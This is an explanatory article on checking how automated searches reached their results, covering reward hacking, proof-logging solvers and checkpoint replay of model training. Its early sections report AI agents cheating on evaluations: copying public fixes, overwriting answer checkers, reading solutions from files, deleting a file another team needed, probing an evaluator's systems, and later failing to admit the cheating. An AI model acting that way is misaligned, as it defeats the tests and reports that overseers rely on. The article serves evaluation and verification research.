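# Verifying how an automated search or optimisation reached its result

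## What a final check can and cannot show

An optimiser is any automated process that searches for an output that scores well on a set goal. Examples include a program that looks for the shortest delivery round, a training run that adjusts a neural network until its errors shrink, and an AI agent that edits code until the code works. People usually judge an optimiser by an end-state test, such as a test suite run on the finished code, which checks only the final output or final state. The optimiser's route consists of the steps it took, the intermediate states it passed through and the information it consulted. Verifying the route means examining that history as well as the final result, through logs, saved states, replays or a reading of the whole run.

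Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a calendar program that shows the wrong date on 29 February. The end-state test consists of 40 automated tests. In one run, the agent reproduces the fault, traces it to a function that counts days and rewrites the function. In another, it finds the maintainers' fix for the same bug in the project's public repository and copies it. Both runs produce identical files that pass all 40 tests.

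Copying a fix is fine, and probably quicker, if the company only wants a working calendar, but the copied run is close to worthless as evidence of whether the agent can fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Real evaluations have this problem too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may have fixed a bug by understanding it or by copying a patch from the project's version history. Behavioural scientists call reaching the same endpoint by different paths equifinality, and *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) applies the term to AI agents. Its example is two human negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats.

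### Reward hacking

If the company did not mean to allow copying, the second run is an illegitimate pass. Many illegitimate passes are cases of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured goal by exploiting a gap between it and the intended goal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats an early example from a 2016 paper, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess and can simply close its cameras. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a measured goal unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true goal. This condition is very strict, because across all possible ways of behaving, including randomised ones, two reward functions that really differ can meet it only if one gives everything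 the same score.

The hacks are often crude. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from eleven public datasets. In one example, an agent overwrites the function that checks its answer. In another, an agent reads the solution to a word game from a file and then makes up plausible guesses. Rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that this share ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

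### Claims about the object alone

Whether it matters how a search reached its result depends on the claim someone wants to make. Some claims are only about the output. If a program reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, whether the program found the factors with a clever method, guessed them or copied them.

This holds even for results that took decades to find. A polynomial map moves each point of a space to another by formulas made of sums and products. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 mathematicians working with the AI model Fable produced a counterexample in three dimensions. Checking it takes two short calculations, which show that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the points (0, 0,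 −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo that, because it would have to send one point back to three places.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" of something that brute force would have been very unlikely to find. He estimates that a polynomial map of that size has only about 120 free coefficients with which to make 1,299 others cancel. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) repeated the check in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Their proof does not rely on how Fable found the map.

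A final check is less conclusive for the calendar code, because forty tests cover forty situations and the claim that the code gives the right date for every day covers many more. That claim is still about the code itself, so if the tests are too thin, the solution is to improve them. A record of the agent's steps would be indirect evidence of whether the code is correct.

### Claims about the search

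Other claims concern the search itself. Suppose a route planner returns a delivery round of 412 km. Adding up the distances confirms the length but doesn't show whether a shorter round exists. Supporting the claim that none does requires an argument that covers every round the planner did not return.

A final check also cannot confirm that an agent succeeded on its first attempt. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. The successful output looks the same whether it came from the only attempt or was the best of fifty. Statisticians call this problem selective reporting. When no effect exists, an analysis still has a 5% chance of crossing the customary threshold for significance, so fifty independent analyses have the same 92% chance of producing at least one "finding". *The ASA Statement on p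 values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, therefore calls for researchers to report all the analyses they ran.

A third example is the claim that a developer did or did not train a model on certain data. At each training step, the software takes a batch of examples, computes how the model's parameters should move for each example (the gradient), and moves them by the average. Different batches can therefore produce the same update. For instance, gradients of 1 and 5 have the same average as gradients of 2 and 4. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that they could swap the examples in a batch for others and get a nearly identical update on standard models and datasets. They call this forging. Because of it, the finished parameters cannot establish that a developer left someone's data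 out. They also argue that even a step-by-step training record cannot formally prove the absence of a data point, which is a reason not to treat any log as conclusive.

Proving that a developer did use the data is also hard. The usual method, a membership inference attack, looks for signs such as unusually low prediction error on the text in question. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that calling a sign unusual requires knowing how often a model that never saw the text would show it. Outsiders cannot find this out, because they cannot retrain a large commercial model without the text.

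In some cases, a test on the finished model can establish that it trained on a particular article, provided the publisher planted evidence beforehand. The publisher adds a random nine-digit number to the article before posting it, then later ranks all possible numbers by the model's error on them, lowest first. If the model never trained on the article, the chance that the true number falls among the top *k* of *N* candidates is at most *k/N*. With a billion candidates and *k* = 1,000, that is one in a million.

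### Claims about later behaviour, and about harm on the way

People mostly run tests to predict something. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), a paper on evaluating robot controllers, gives a short proof that such predictions can fail badly. In its example, a system's state is a single number, *x*. At each step *x* grows by a tenth and the controller adds a correction; the run fails if *x* reaches 1 or −1. The first controller always subtracts 0.6*x*, so *x* halves at every step. The second does the same while *x* is between −0.5 and 0.5, and does nothing outside that range.

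In tests that start between −0.5 and 0.5, the two controllers produce identical actions, states and results. From a starting point of 0.6, the first controller brings *x* to 0.3, then 0.15, and on towards zero. Under the second, *x* rises to 0.66, then 0.73, and passes 1 on the sixth step. If starting points are spread evenly from −0.95 to 0.95, the first controller always succeeds and the second succeeds about 53% of the time.

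A log would not have helped here, because the two routes are also identical on the tested starting points. Only tests from new starting points can distinguish the controllers. Checking the route improves prediction when the routes differ in a way that affects future cases. The copied bug fix is an example, because copying works only for bugs that somebody has already fixed in public.

A wider check of the end state can catch some of the harm done along the way. In one of Gray Swan's tests, as Faisal describes it, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed. A check on free space alone would pass that run, but comparing the whole store before and after would catch the deletion. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business workflows, 81% of 79,853 failed trials would have passed a weak check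 that required only a clean finish and at least one action that changed the records. The benchmark's fuller comparison of final records found unintended extra changes in 43% of the failures.

Some harm leaves no trace where the tester looks. For example, an agent might open a patient's file without permission and change nothing. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a real case. During a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, and AISI learned of it from a security alert. A check on whether the model had submitted the right answer would have recorded an ordinary failure.

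### Three families of route check

Process logging means keeping a record while the optimiser runs and reading plain facts from it, such as how many attempts it made and which files and websites it used. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba logged each coding agent's commands, network accesses, version-control operations and final patch, along with the files it opened and edited.

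The strength of the evidence in a run's record depends on who or what wrote each part. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish between material from the benchmark (the tasks and the grading), the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and prompts) and the model itself. A command in the scaffold's record is good evidence that the command ran, while the model's own explanation is weaker evidence. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the attempts either.

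Intermediate-state checks test a stage before the final result, such as a saved copy of a half-trained model or one line of a proof. The record must contain the states and whatever is needed to get from one to the next. Thudi and colleagues describe a scheme for model training in which the developer saves copies of the model along with the data and settings for each step. A verifier then redoes a step from one saved copy and measures how far the result is from the next. A small distance is acceptable because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The developer being checked writes the record, and a match shows only that the step is plausible, not that it happened. For AI agents, *GroundEval* (2026) applies fixed rules to visible actions rather than the model's private reasoning, for example checking whether the agent had the right to see the evidence it used.

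A trajectory audit assesses the recorded run as a whole. The reviewer can be a person, a set of fixed rules or a reviewer model, which is a language model that checks the log against written criteria. The evaluation software normally produces the log. An audit needs the agent's instructions as well as its actions, because a web search can be allowed in one task and cheating in another. AISI uses a reviewer model to label both whole runs and single actions, and its staff also read transcripts manually. Evaluators disagree about whether reading them manually is worth the effort.

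### Measuring a check

Reviewers make mistakes, so the error rates of a route check need to be measured too. If 100 runs pass the end-state test, 10 of them illegitimately, and a route check flags 17, then at least 7 of the flagged runs are legitimate.

| | Truly illegitimate | Truly legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

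The detection rate is the share of illegitimate runs that the check flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate runs that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are illegitimate, here 8 of 17, or 47%. More than half of the flagged runs are therefore legitimate, even though the false-alarm rate is 10%. Precision falls further as cheating becomes rarer.

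Real checks differ widely on these measures. Quan and colleagues had six language models classify about 5,000 responses and agent runs as hacking or clean. At the same cut-off, the false-alarm rate was 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano.

Coverage is the share of the route that a check can examine and the share of possible kinds of fault that it can detect. The table does not show coverage, and poor coverage can make the table wrong. Suppose the log omits network traffic, and three of the 81 runs in the "legitimate" column copied their fix over the network. If the people who decided which runs were truly legitimate used the same log, they missed those three as well, and nobody knows that the real detection rate is 8 of 13, or 62%.

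For the same reason, the number of flagged runs is a poor estimate of how much cheating took place. In the invented table, the check flags 17 runs when the true number is 10. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because its reviewer model misses cases. That holds only if there are few false alarms, which AISI revised the reviewer several times to reduce. Which error matters more depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues note that someone looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, can tolerate false alarms and sort through them by hand. Correcting a benchmark score for cheating requires knowing both error rates.

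## Solvers that write a proof of their search

The route planner that returned a 412 km round could not show that no shorter round exists. Constraint solvers can already deal with this problem by writing a proof while they search. A separate, much simpler program then checks the proof.

Many of these solvers deal with Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem has variables, each of which can be true or false, and clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, such as "a or not b", at least one of which must hold. The solver looks for values that satisfy every clause. Anyone can check the values it finds by going through the clauses one by one, but if it reports that no such values exist, there are no values to check.

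One SAT problem is whether the numbers from 1 to *n* can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with *a*² + *b*² = *c*²). *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on. A computer can check a valid grouping of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. For 7,825, the solver has to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ groupings, and its final output is the word UNSAT.

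A certifying algorithm outputs a certificate along with its answer, so that an independent program can check the answer. A solution is its own certificate, but if the answer is that no solution exists, the certificate is a proof. Writing that proof during the search is called proof logging.

### A proof in two lines

A typical modern SAT solver guesses values for some variables and works out what follows. When this leads to a conflict, the solver derives a new clause, called a learned clause, that stops it from repeating the same combination of guesses. *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) explains that logging a proof takes little more than writing out the learned clauses in order. The last line is the empty clause, which cannot be satisfied because it contains no alternatives.

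The checker confirms each line by unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's alternatives are false, the remaining one must be true, which may force values in other clauses. To test a new clause, the checker assumes that all its alternatives are false and follows the forced values, without guessing any others. If some clause ends up with no alternatives left, the assumption contradicts the earlier clauses, so the new clause follows from them.

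Take these four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Line 5, the first line of the proof, is the clause "a". The checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true. Clause 2 requires a to be true or b to be false, and neither holds. This is a contradiction, so the checker accepts line 5.

Line 6 is the empty clause, so this time there is nothing to assume. Line 5 forces a to be true, and clause 3 then forces b to be true, which leaves no way to satisfy clause 4. The four clauses therefore have no solution. With two variables, trying all four combinations would be just as easy, but in a large formula a single learned clause can rule out an enormous number of combinations.

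*The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) defines DRAT, the standard format for such proofs. DRAT also allows lines that delete a clause. These lines reduce the checker's work, and they need no check themselves because removing a clause cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable.

DRAT's other extension lets a line add a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding it cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. Solvers need this to exploit symmetry. The two groups in the Pythagorean problem are interchangeable, so if there is a solution, there is one with the number 2,520 in the first group. The solver can therefore add a clause that puts it there, although no earlier clause implies this.

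To test such a clause, the checker starts from one of its alternatives, say x. For every existing clause that contains "not x", it joins the rest of that clause to the new one and tests the combination by unit propagation. If all these tests succeed, making x true repairs any solution that violates the new clause. The change could only break clauses that contain "not x", and the tests guarantee that another alternative in each of those is already true. Breaking a real symmetry takes many such steps with extra variables.

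A DRAT checker must find which clauses force which values, whereas the newer LRAT format lists those clauses as hints. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) illustrates this with the same four clauses, where line 5 carries the hint "1, 2" and line 6 the hint "5, 3, 4". A checker that only follows hints can be small enough to verify formally, which means proving, with a machine-checked proof, that it accepts only valid certificates.

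### Proving that nothing is cheaper

VeriPB, a proof format and checker for optimisation, uses pseudo-Boolean constraints instead of clauses, which are awkward for reasoning about objective values. Pseudo-Boolean constraints are inequalities with whole-number coefficients over variables that are 0 or 1.

Suppose three corridors connect three rooms in a triangle, and a guard in a room can watch both corridors that start there. The variables x, y and z are each 1 if their room has a guard and 0 otherwise. Watching every corridor requires x + y ≥ 1, y + z ≥ 1 and x + z ≥ 1, and the number of guards to minimise is x + y + z.

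The solver finds a solution with guards in the first two rooms and logs it. The checker confirms that it works and uses two guards. The proof may now use the constraint x + y + z ≤ 1, which only a solution with fewer guards could satisfy. Adding up the three corridor constraints gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≥ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, it must be at least 2. That contradicts the new constraint, so no solution uses fewer than two guards. The rounding step matters because half a guard in each room would satisfy all three corridor constraints with a total of 1.5 guards.

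This kind of arithmetic can also shorten ordinary SAT proofs. *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) applies it to constraints on whether the number of true variables is odd or even. Compared with DRAT, its method reduced logging overhead, proof size and checking time by a factor of ten or more.

### A planner that logs its reasoning

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to A\*, a common algorithm for finding the lowest-cost sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. A\* keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored, and always continues from the one with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimates are never too high and the program has no bugs, the first plan it completes has the lowest possible cost. A separate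 validator can confirm that the plan works and what it costs, while the certificate has to show that no plan has a lower cost.

A direct road from a depot to a port costs 5. The route through a village costs 2 to the village and 4 from there to the port. A\* returns the direct road without exploring the village, because 2 plus the estimated 4 is more than 5.

The certificate describes a set of combinations of place and cost so far. In this example the set contains the depot at any cost, the village at a cost of 1 or more and the port at a cost of 5 or more. The planner then proves three lemmas about it:

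- **Initial state:** the set contains the starting point, which is the depot at cost 0.
- **Inductivity:** no action leads out of the set. From the depot, the roads lead to the port at a cost of at least 5 and to the village at a cost of at least 2. From the village at a cost of 1 or more, the road leads to the port at a cost of at least 5.
- **Goal:** the set does not contain the port at a cost below 5.

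Every combination the lorry can reach therefore lies inside the set, and no plan has a cost below 5. The village's threshold of 1 comes from the estimate, since a cost of 1 so far plus at least 4 remaining gives a total of at least 5. The estimate needs its own proof, and Dold and colleagues show how to log one for two common kinds of estimate. A\* does not know the final cost while it is searching, so it logs placeholders and defines them at the end.

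Dold and colleagues argue mathematically that logging slows the planner by no more than a constant factor. They give no measured running times.

### What the proofs cost

Writing a proof usually adds little to a solver's running time. Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues added VeriPB logging to an optimisation solver in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025). The median slowdown was 10.7%, although the running time at least doubled for a tenth of the problems. Philipp's logging for clingo, a solver for logic programs, added about 16% to the running time. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) reports an overhead below 6% for a program that simplifies integer problems before another solver runs.

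Checking the proof is the slow part. In the experiments by Ihalainen and colleagues, the median check took almost six times as long as solving the problem with logging on. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025), which covers problems with several objectives, reports that checking took on average 10 to 30 times as long as solving. Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2025), in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)*, also found logging practical but checking still a challenge.

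The largest proofs come from mathematics. Schur number five is the largest *n* for which the numbers from 1 to *n* can be coloured with five colours without giving *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* the same colour. Heule proved in *Schur Number Five* (2017) that it is 160. The Pythagorean result has a second entry below because *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) rebuilt the proof and checked it again, this time with a formally verified checker.

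| Proof | Solving, CPU years | Converting and checking, CPU years | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, original check | 4.0 | 1.8 | almost 200 TB |
| Pythagorean triples, verified checker | 1.4 (rebuilding the proof) | 9.5 | 389 TB |
| Schur number five, verified checker | 14 | 36 | 2,180 TB, compressed |

Most of the extra computing time in the lower two rows went to verified checking, which was slow at the time. The proofs first had to be converted to a more detailed format, which alone took more than 20 of the 36 CPU years for Schur number five. Checkers have since become much faster. On large proofs of up to 4.6 GB, Philipp's verified LRAT checker was as fast as the best unverified one on a single processor thread, and with eight threads it took 38% of the time.

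Storage is also a problem. Heule and colleagues could compress their proof only to 14 TB, which was too large to share, so they published 68 GB of files that record how they divided the problem into cases. Anyone can regenerate the full proof from these files in about 13,000 CPU hours.

### Wrong answers that came to light

Ihalainen and colleagues tested a solver that repeatedly passes a smaller optimisation problem to a second program, often the commercial solver Gurobi. Gurobi is fast partly because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers checked the optimality claims with a proof-writing solver and found that Gurobi had wrongly claimed an optimum nine times, on four of the benchmark problems. Exact SCIP, a solver mode designed to avoid rounding errors, produced four more wrong results.

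According to *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024), wrong answers used to be a serious problem in SAT solving. The field has nearly eliminated them by requiring solvers to produce proofs, as the main track of the SAT competitions has done for about ten years. MaxSAT, the optimisation version of the problem, adopted proofs much later, and even the best MaxSAT solvers have repeatedly given wrong results in the field's evaluations.

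Philipp had AI agents write formally verified checkers for several kinds of solver and found further errors in the process. The widely used solver z3 reported that there is no set B of numbers from 0 to 3 that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four members, but {0, 1, 2, 3} is such a set. The solver clasp, which is part of clingo, reported "unsatisfiable" for a program with two solutions. In another case, where there were two costs to minimise in order of priority, it reported an optimum of (1, 2) when (1, −2) was possible.

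Some of these finds came from differential testing, which runs several programs on the same problem and compares their answers, rather than from proofs. With a different setting, clasp itself finds the better solution of cost (1, −2), which is enough to refute the first answer. A better test of the final answer can therefore expose a false claim that nothing better exists, if another search happens to find something better. When every solver reports that there is nothing to find, they could all be wrong, and only a proof can settle the matter.

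The checkers had bugs as well. The standard program drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so it takes −010 to mean −8. Given a formula that requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, with the 10 written as 010, it finds a contradiction and accepts a one-line proof that no solution exists. A related tool accepts the empty clause without justification. Bugs like these are the reason for formally verified checkers, but even those contain some unverified code. Philipp found that someone could swap two exit commands in an early version of his checker and make it print "verified" for every proof it rejected. The formal verification still succeeded because it didn't cover the code that printed the result.

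A sound checker cannot accept a wrong claim about the formula, but a correct answer can still go unconfirmed. Philipp's two checkers accepted the certificates from 15,662 of 15,693 clingo runs. The other 31 runs, or 0.2%, produced no valid proof, and clingo wrote no proof for a further 322 runs because they used unsupported options. Ihalainen and colleagues could not check 29 of 741 proofs within ten hours. Such cases are false alarms only if someone treats a missing confirmation as evidence of an error.

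### A justification rather than a history

A proof of this kind establishes that the answer is right. It need not record how the solver found the answer, and in practice the steps in the proof often differ from the steps of the search.

In the fastest proof-writing set-up that Ihalainen and colleagues tested, Gurobi does most of the optimisation and writes no proof. Once the solver has what appears to be the best solution, a second program, RoundingSat, solves the last optimisation step again and logs a proof of it. The certificate therefore contains none of Gurobi's steps. In some configurations the log also differs from what RoundingSat does, because RoundingSat works with a constraint that is not valid for the whole problem, while the log contains a conditional version that is valid.

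The search method does not have to resemble the proof. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) describes a solver that represents formulas as decision diagrams rather than guessing values and learning from conflicts, but still outputs a list of clauses that a DRAT-style checker can read.

A checker can use the certificate to confirm that the answer is true without trusting the solver, so a bug in Gurobi or A\* cannot make a false certificate valid. The checker also has exact rules for every line, which graders of informal mathematics lack. But the certificate does not show how many attempts failed, how much computing the solver used or whether it copied the proof from somewhere. To establish what a computer did, a verifier needs other evidence, such as a replay of the computation from saved states.

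### From the problem to the formula

The checker tests the proof only against the formula, which someone has to translate from the original problem. In the Pythagorean problem, each triple becomes two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of the numbers to be in the first group and the other requires at least one to be outside it. If the translating program left out a triple, the negative result would still hold, because adding the missing clauses could not make the formula solvable. But if it added 3, 4 and 6 by mistake, the formula might be unsolvable only because of that error, and the checker would still accept the proof.

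Heule and colleagues kept their translating program to 19 lines of code so that people could check it by eye. Heule's translating program for Schur number five was about as short, and translation was the only step he did not formally verify. He verified the more error-prone step of breaking the symmetry between the colours with a proof that added almost a million clauses.

Philipp describes a solver, Sundance, that ignores some commands in its input and keeps using assumptions the user has withdrawn. It reported that an input containing such commands had no solution, and wrote a proof. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof, which was valid, but for a different problem from the one the user had posed.

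In many applications, users describe a problem in a high-level language and a program called a grounder turns it into a formula. For example, the statement "every pigeon sits in some hole" becomes a separate statement for each pigeon, listing every hole. In *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) built a grounder that logs every rewriting step. Each log line gives the rule and where in the statement the grounder applied it. The rules include replacing "every pigeon" with a list of pigeons, replacing a known fact with "true" and dropping statements that have become trivially true. A checker starts from the user's description, repeats the steps and compares the result with the formula. A SAT proof can then cover the solver's work on that formula.

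Checking took up to two or three times as long as grounding in most cases. The checker ran out of memory on 66 of the 505 problems that the grounder had completed. The system accepts only statements in a restricted form. Van Caudenberg and colleagues argue informally that each rule preserves the meaning of the description, but they have not yet formally verified the checker.

*PBLean* (2026) checks VeriPB proofs inside Lean, a program for writing and checking formal mathematics, together with a proof that the translation is correct. This gives a theorem about the original objects, such as graphs or colourings. The problems are still small. For example, the proof that three colours are not enough for the Schur problem up to 14 has 42 variables, whereas Schur number five has 805.

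The formal description can still be wrong. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024), which discusses what people must trust in a solver-made proof, concludes that there is no formal way to guarantee that a conjecture has been encoded correctly. Van Caudenberg and colleagues give a small example in which two pigeons each need their own hole but there is only one hole, so no solution should exist. But if the user also lists one of the pigeons as a hole, the solver finds a solution, because the description doesn't rule out putting a pigeon in a pigeon.

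## Replaying a model's training from saved checkpoints

Suppose a hospital pays a cloud provider to train a model on the hospital's records for an agreed number of steps with agreed settings. The hospital gets back the model's weights, a long list of numbers. It can test how well the model works, but it cannot tell from the weights, or from a certificate like a solver's, whether the provider ran every step, kept to the settings or mixed in other data.

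In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that the trainer keep a log detailed enough for someone else to redo any part of the run. They wanted to settle disputes over who trained a model, and to check the work of outside computers that share a training job. Thudi and colleagues had this scheme in mind when they discussed forged training records.

### The log and the check

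The log has four parts:

- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals
- the data order, a list of the examples in each batch
- hashes of those examples, so that the trainer cannot swap them later (a hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible)
- hyperparameters, such as the size of each update, and other auxiliary data, such as the network's architecture and the formula for its error

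The verifier first checks the starting weights. New networks start from random numbers, and a statistical test shows whether the logged starting weights fit the claimed distribution. Without this test, someone could take another person's finished model, train it a little further and claim that its weights were a lucky random start. In ResNet-20, a small image classifier, at least one layer stopped looking random to the test after an average of only seven training steps. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own log.

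Next, the verifier chooses to redo the intervals where the weights moved furthest between neighbouring checkpoints in each epoch (one pass through the data). Honest updates tend to be small, while a log spliced together from two unrelated runs has a jump where the runs meet. When Jia and colleagues made such logs, the jump was far larger than any honest update, so checking the largest move in each epoch found it. Checking the same number of steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

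The verifier then reruns the training for each chosen interval on the logged batches and accepts the interval if the result is within a threshold distance of the next checkpoint.

### Why the verifier checks short stretches

The threshold allows for rounding. Computers keep a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With four digits, 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1000 if the machine works from the left, because rounding removes each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1001. Graphics processors (GPUs) divide large sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU divide them differently.

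Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so these differences build up. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 200 epochs of 390 steps and measured the error of a replay on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Replaying a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Replaying the whole run, with the same starting weights and the same data order, gave about 0.95.

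An honest end-to-end replay therefore ends up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model does, so no threshold could separate honest logs from false ones. Over short intervals, an honest replay stays much closer to the original than an unrelated model does, which leaves room for a threshold. Software settings that force a fixed order of operations cut the end-to-end error to about 0.57, but they slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point and did not help with the larger ResNet-50.

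### Storage and recomputation

Many developers already save one checkpoint per epoch. A log with only those checkpoints needs no extra storage for weights, and the replay error stays well below 1. But each interval between checkpoints is then a full epoch, so redoing one interval per epoch means redoing the entire training run.

Saving ten checkpoints per epoch, one every 39 steps, takes ten times the storage of saving one per epoch, and replaying one interval per epoch repeats 10% of the training. In general, with *c* checkpoints and *q* replays per epoch, the verifier repeats *q/c* of the training. Storing the weights with half the usual number of bits halves the storage and adds little error.

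Frequent checkpoints take more storage as models get larger. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) report in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that saving the weights of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, takes 2.78 GB per step.

The verifier also needs the training examples for every interval it redoes. Redoing 10% of each epoch for 200 epochs exposes practically the whole dataset to the verifier, because the chance that it never sees a given example is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion.

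Later research found the original scheme less secure than its designers had hoped. Newer designs still replay saved intervals but change how the verifier chooses them, when the trainer commits to the log and how the comparison handles rounding.

### How many intervals to replay

Many newer designs choose intervals at random, which makes the chance of detection easy to calculate. Suppose a run has *n* intervals, *m* of them falsified, and the verifier replays *k*. There are C(*n*, *k*) equally likely ways to choose *k* intervals from *n*. The verifier misses everything only if all *k* come from the *n* − *m* honest ones, which can happen in C(*n* − *m*, *k*) ways. The chance of catching at least one falsified interval is therefore

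1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If 10 of 1,000 training intervals are falsified, replaying 50 chosen at random gives about a 40% chance of catching at least one, and a 95% chance takes about 260 replays. If 100 are falsified, 29 replays are enough for a 95% chance. If only one is falsified, the chance of catching it equals the fraction of intervals replayed, so the verifier needs 950 replays to reach 95%.

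Random replay is good at catching a provider who skips work to save money, because the provider would have to falsify many intervals to save much. If 1% of the intervals are false, about 300 replays give a 95% chance of detection whether the run has ten thousand intervals or a million, so longer runs need a smaller share of their intervals replayed. Random replay is poor at catching tampering confined to one or two intervals.

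The formula assumes that a replay always detects a falsified interval, and that the trainer cannot predict the choice or change the log afterwards.

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tried to improve on blind sampling by taking part of the sample from steps where the reported error or the size of the update looked unusual. In tests on 200-step fine-tuning runs of a model with 7 billion parameters, the unusual group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate (the setting that scales each update), but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

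On a smaller model, Xia and colleagues chose sample sizes that gave at least a 90% chance of including a falsified step. They set these sizes using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor would not have. Guided sampling cut the median audit time by 49% and 67%, compared with uniform sampling, in two tests with altered learning rates. When the skipped updates all fell outside the unusual group, the audit took 38% longer.

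### Fixing the log before the draw

If the trainer could edit the log after learning which intervals the verifier will replay, it could run only those intervals honestly. Newer designs therefore make the trainer commit to the log first. The trainer hashes every checkpoint, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, forming a Merkle tree. Publishing the last hash commits the trainer to the whole log, because changing any checkpoint would change that hash.

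The verifier draws the sample only after the trainer has published the hash, ideally using public randomness that did not exist at the time of publication. The trainer then reveals the chosen checkpoints and the few hashes that connect each one to the published value. A trainer can hash invented numbers, so the commitment does not prove that the log is true.

Each checkpoint must also contain everything that affects the next step. For example, many training methods maintain running averages of past gradients. Xia and colleagues store these averages along with the state of the random number generator and the position in the data.

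A provider could also log one run honestly and deliver a different model. To address this risk, *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a procedure that replays a sample of updates and checks whether the delivered checkpoint belongs to the log and whether the training software came from a known build.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) adapts hash commitments for scientific work. A scientist publishes a hash for each epoch on a public ledger, and the ledger's next entry determines which segments a colleague will replay. The scientist can then delete the other checkpoints, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The colleague also trains a reference model and checks whether the statistics of the submitted gradients look like those of honest training.

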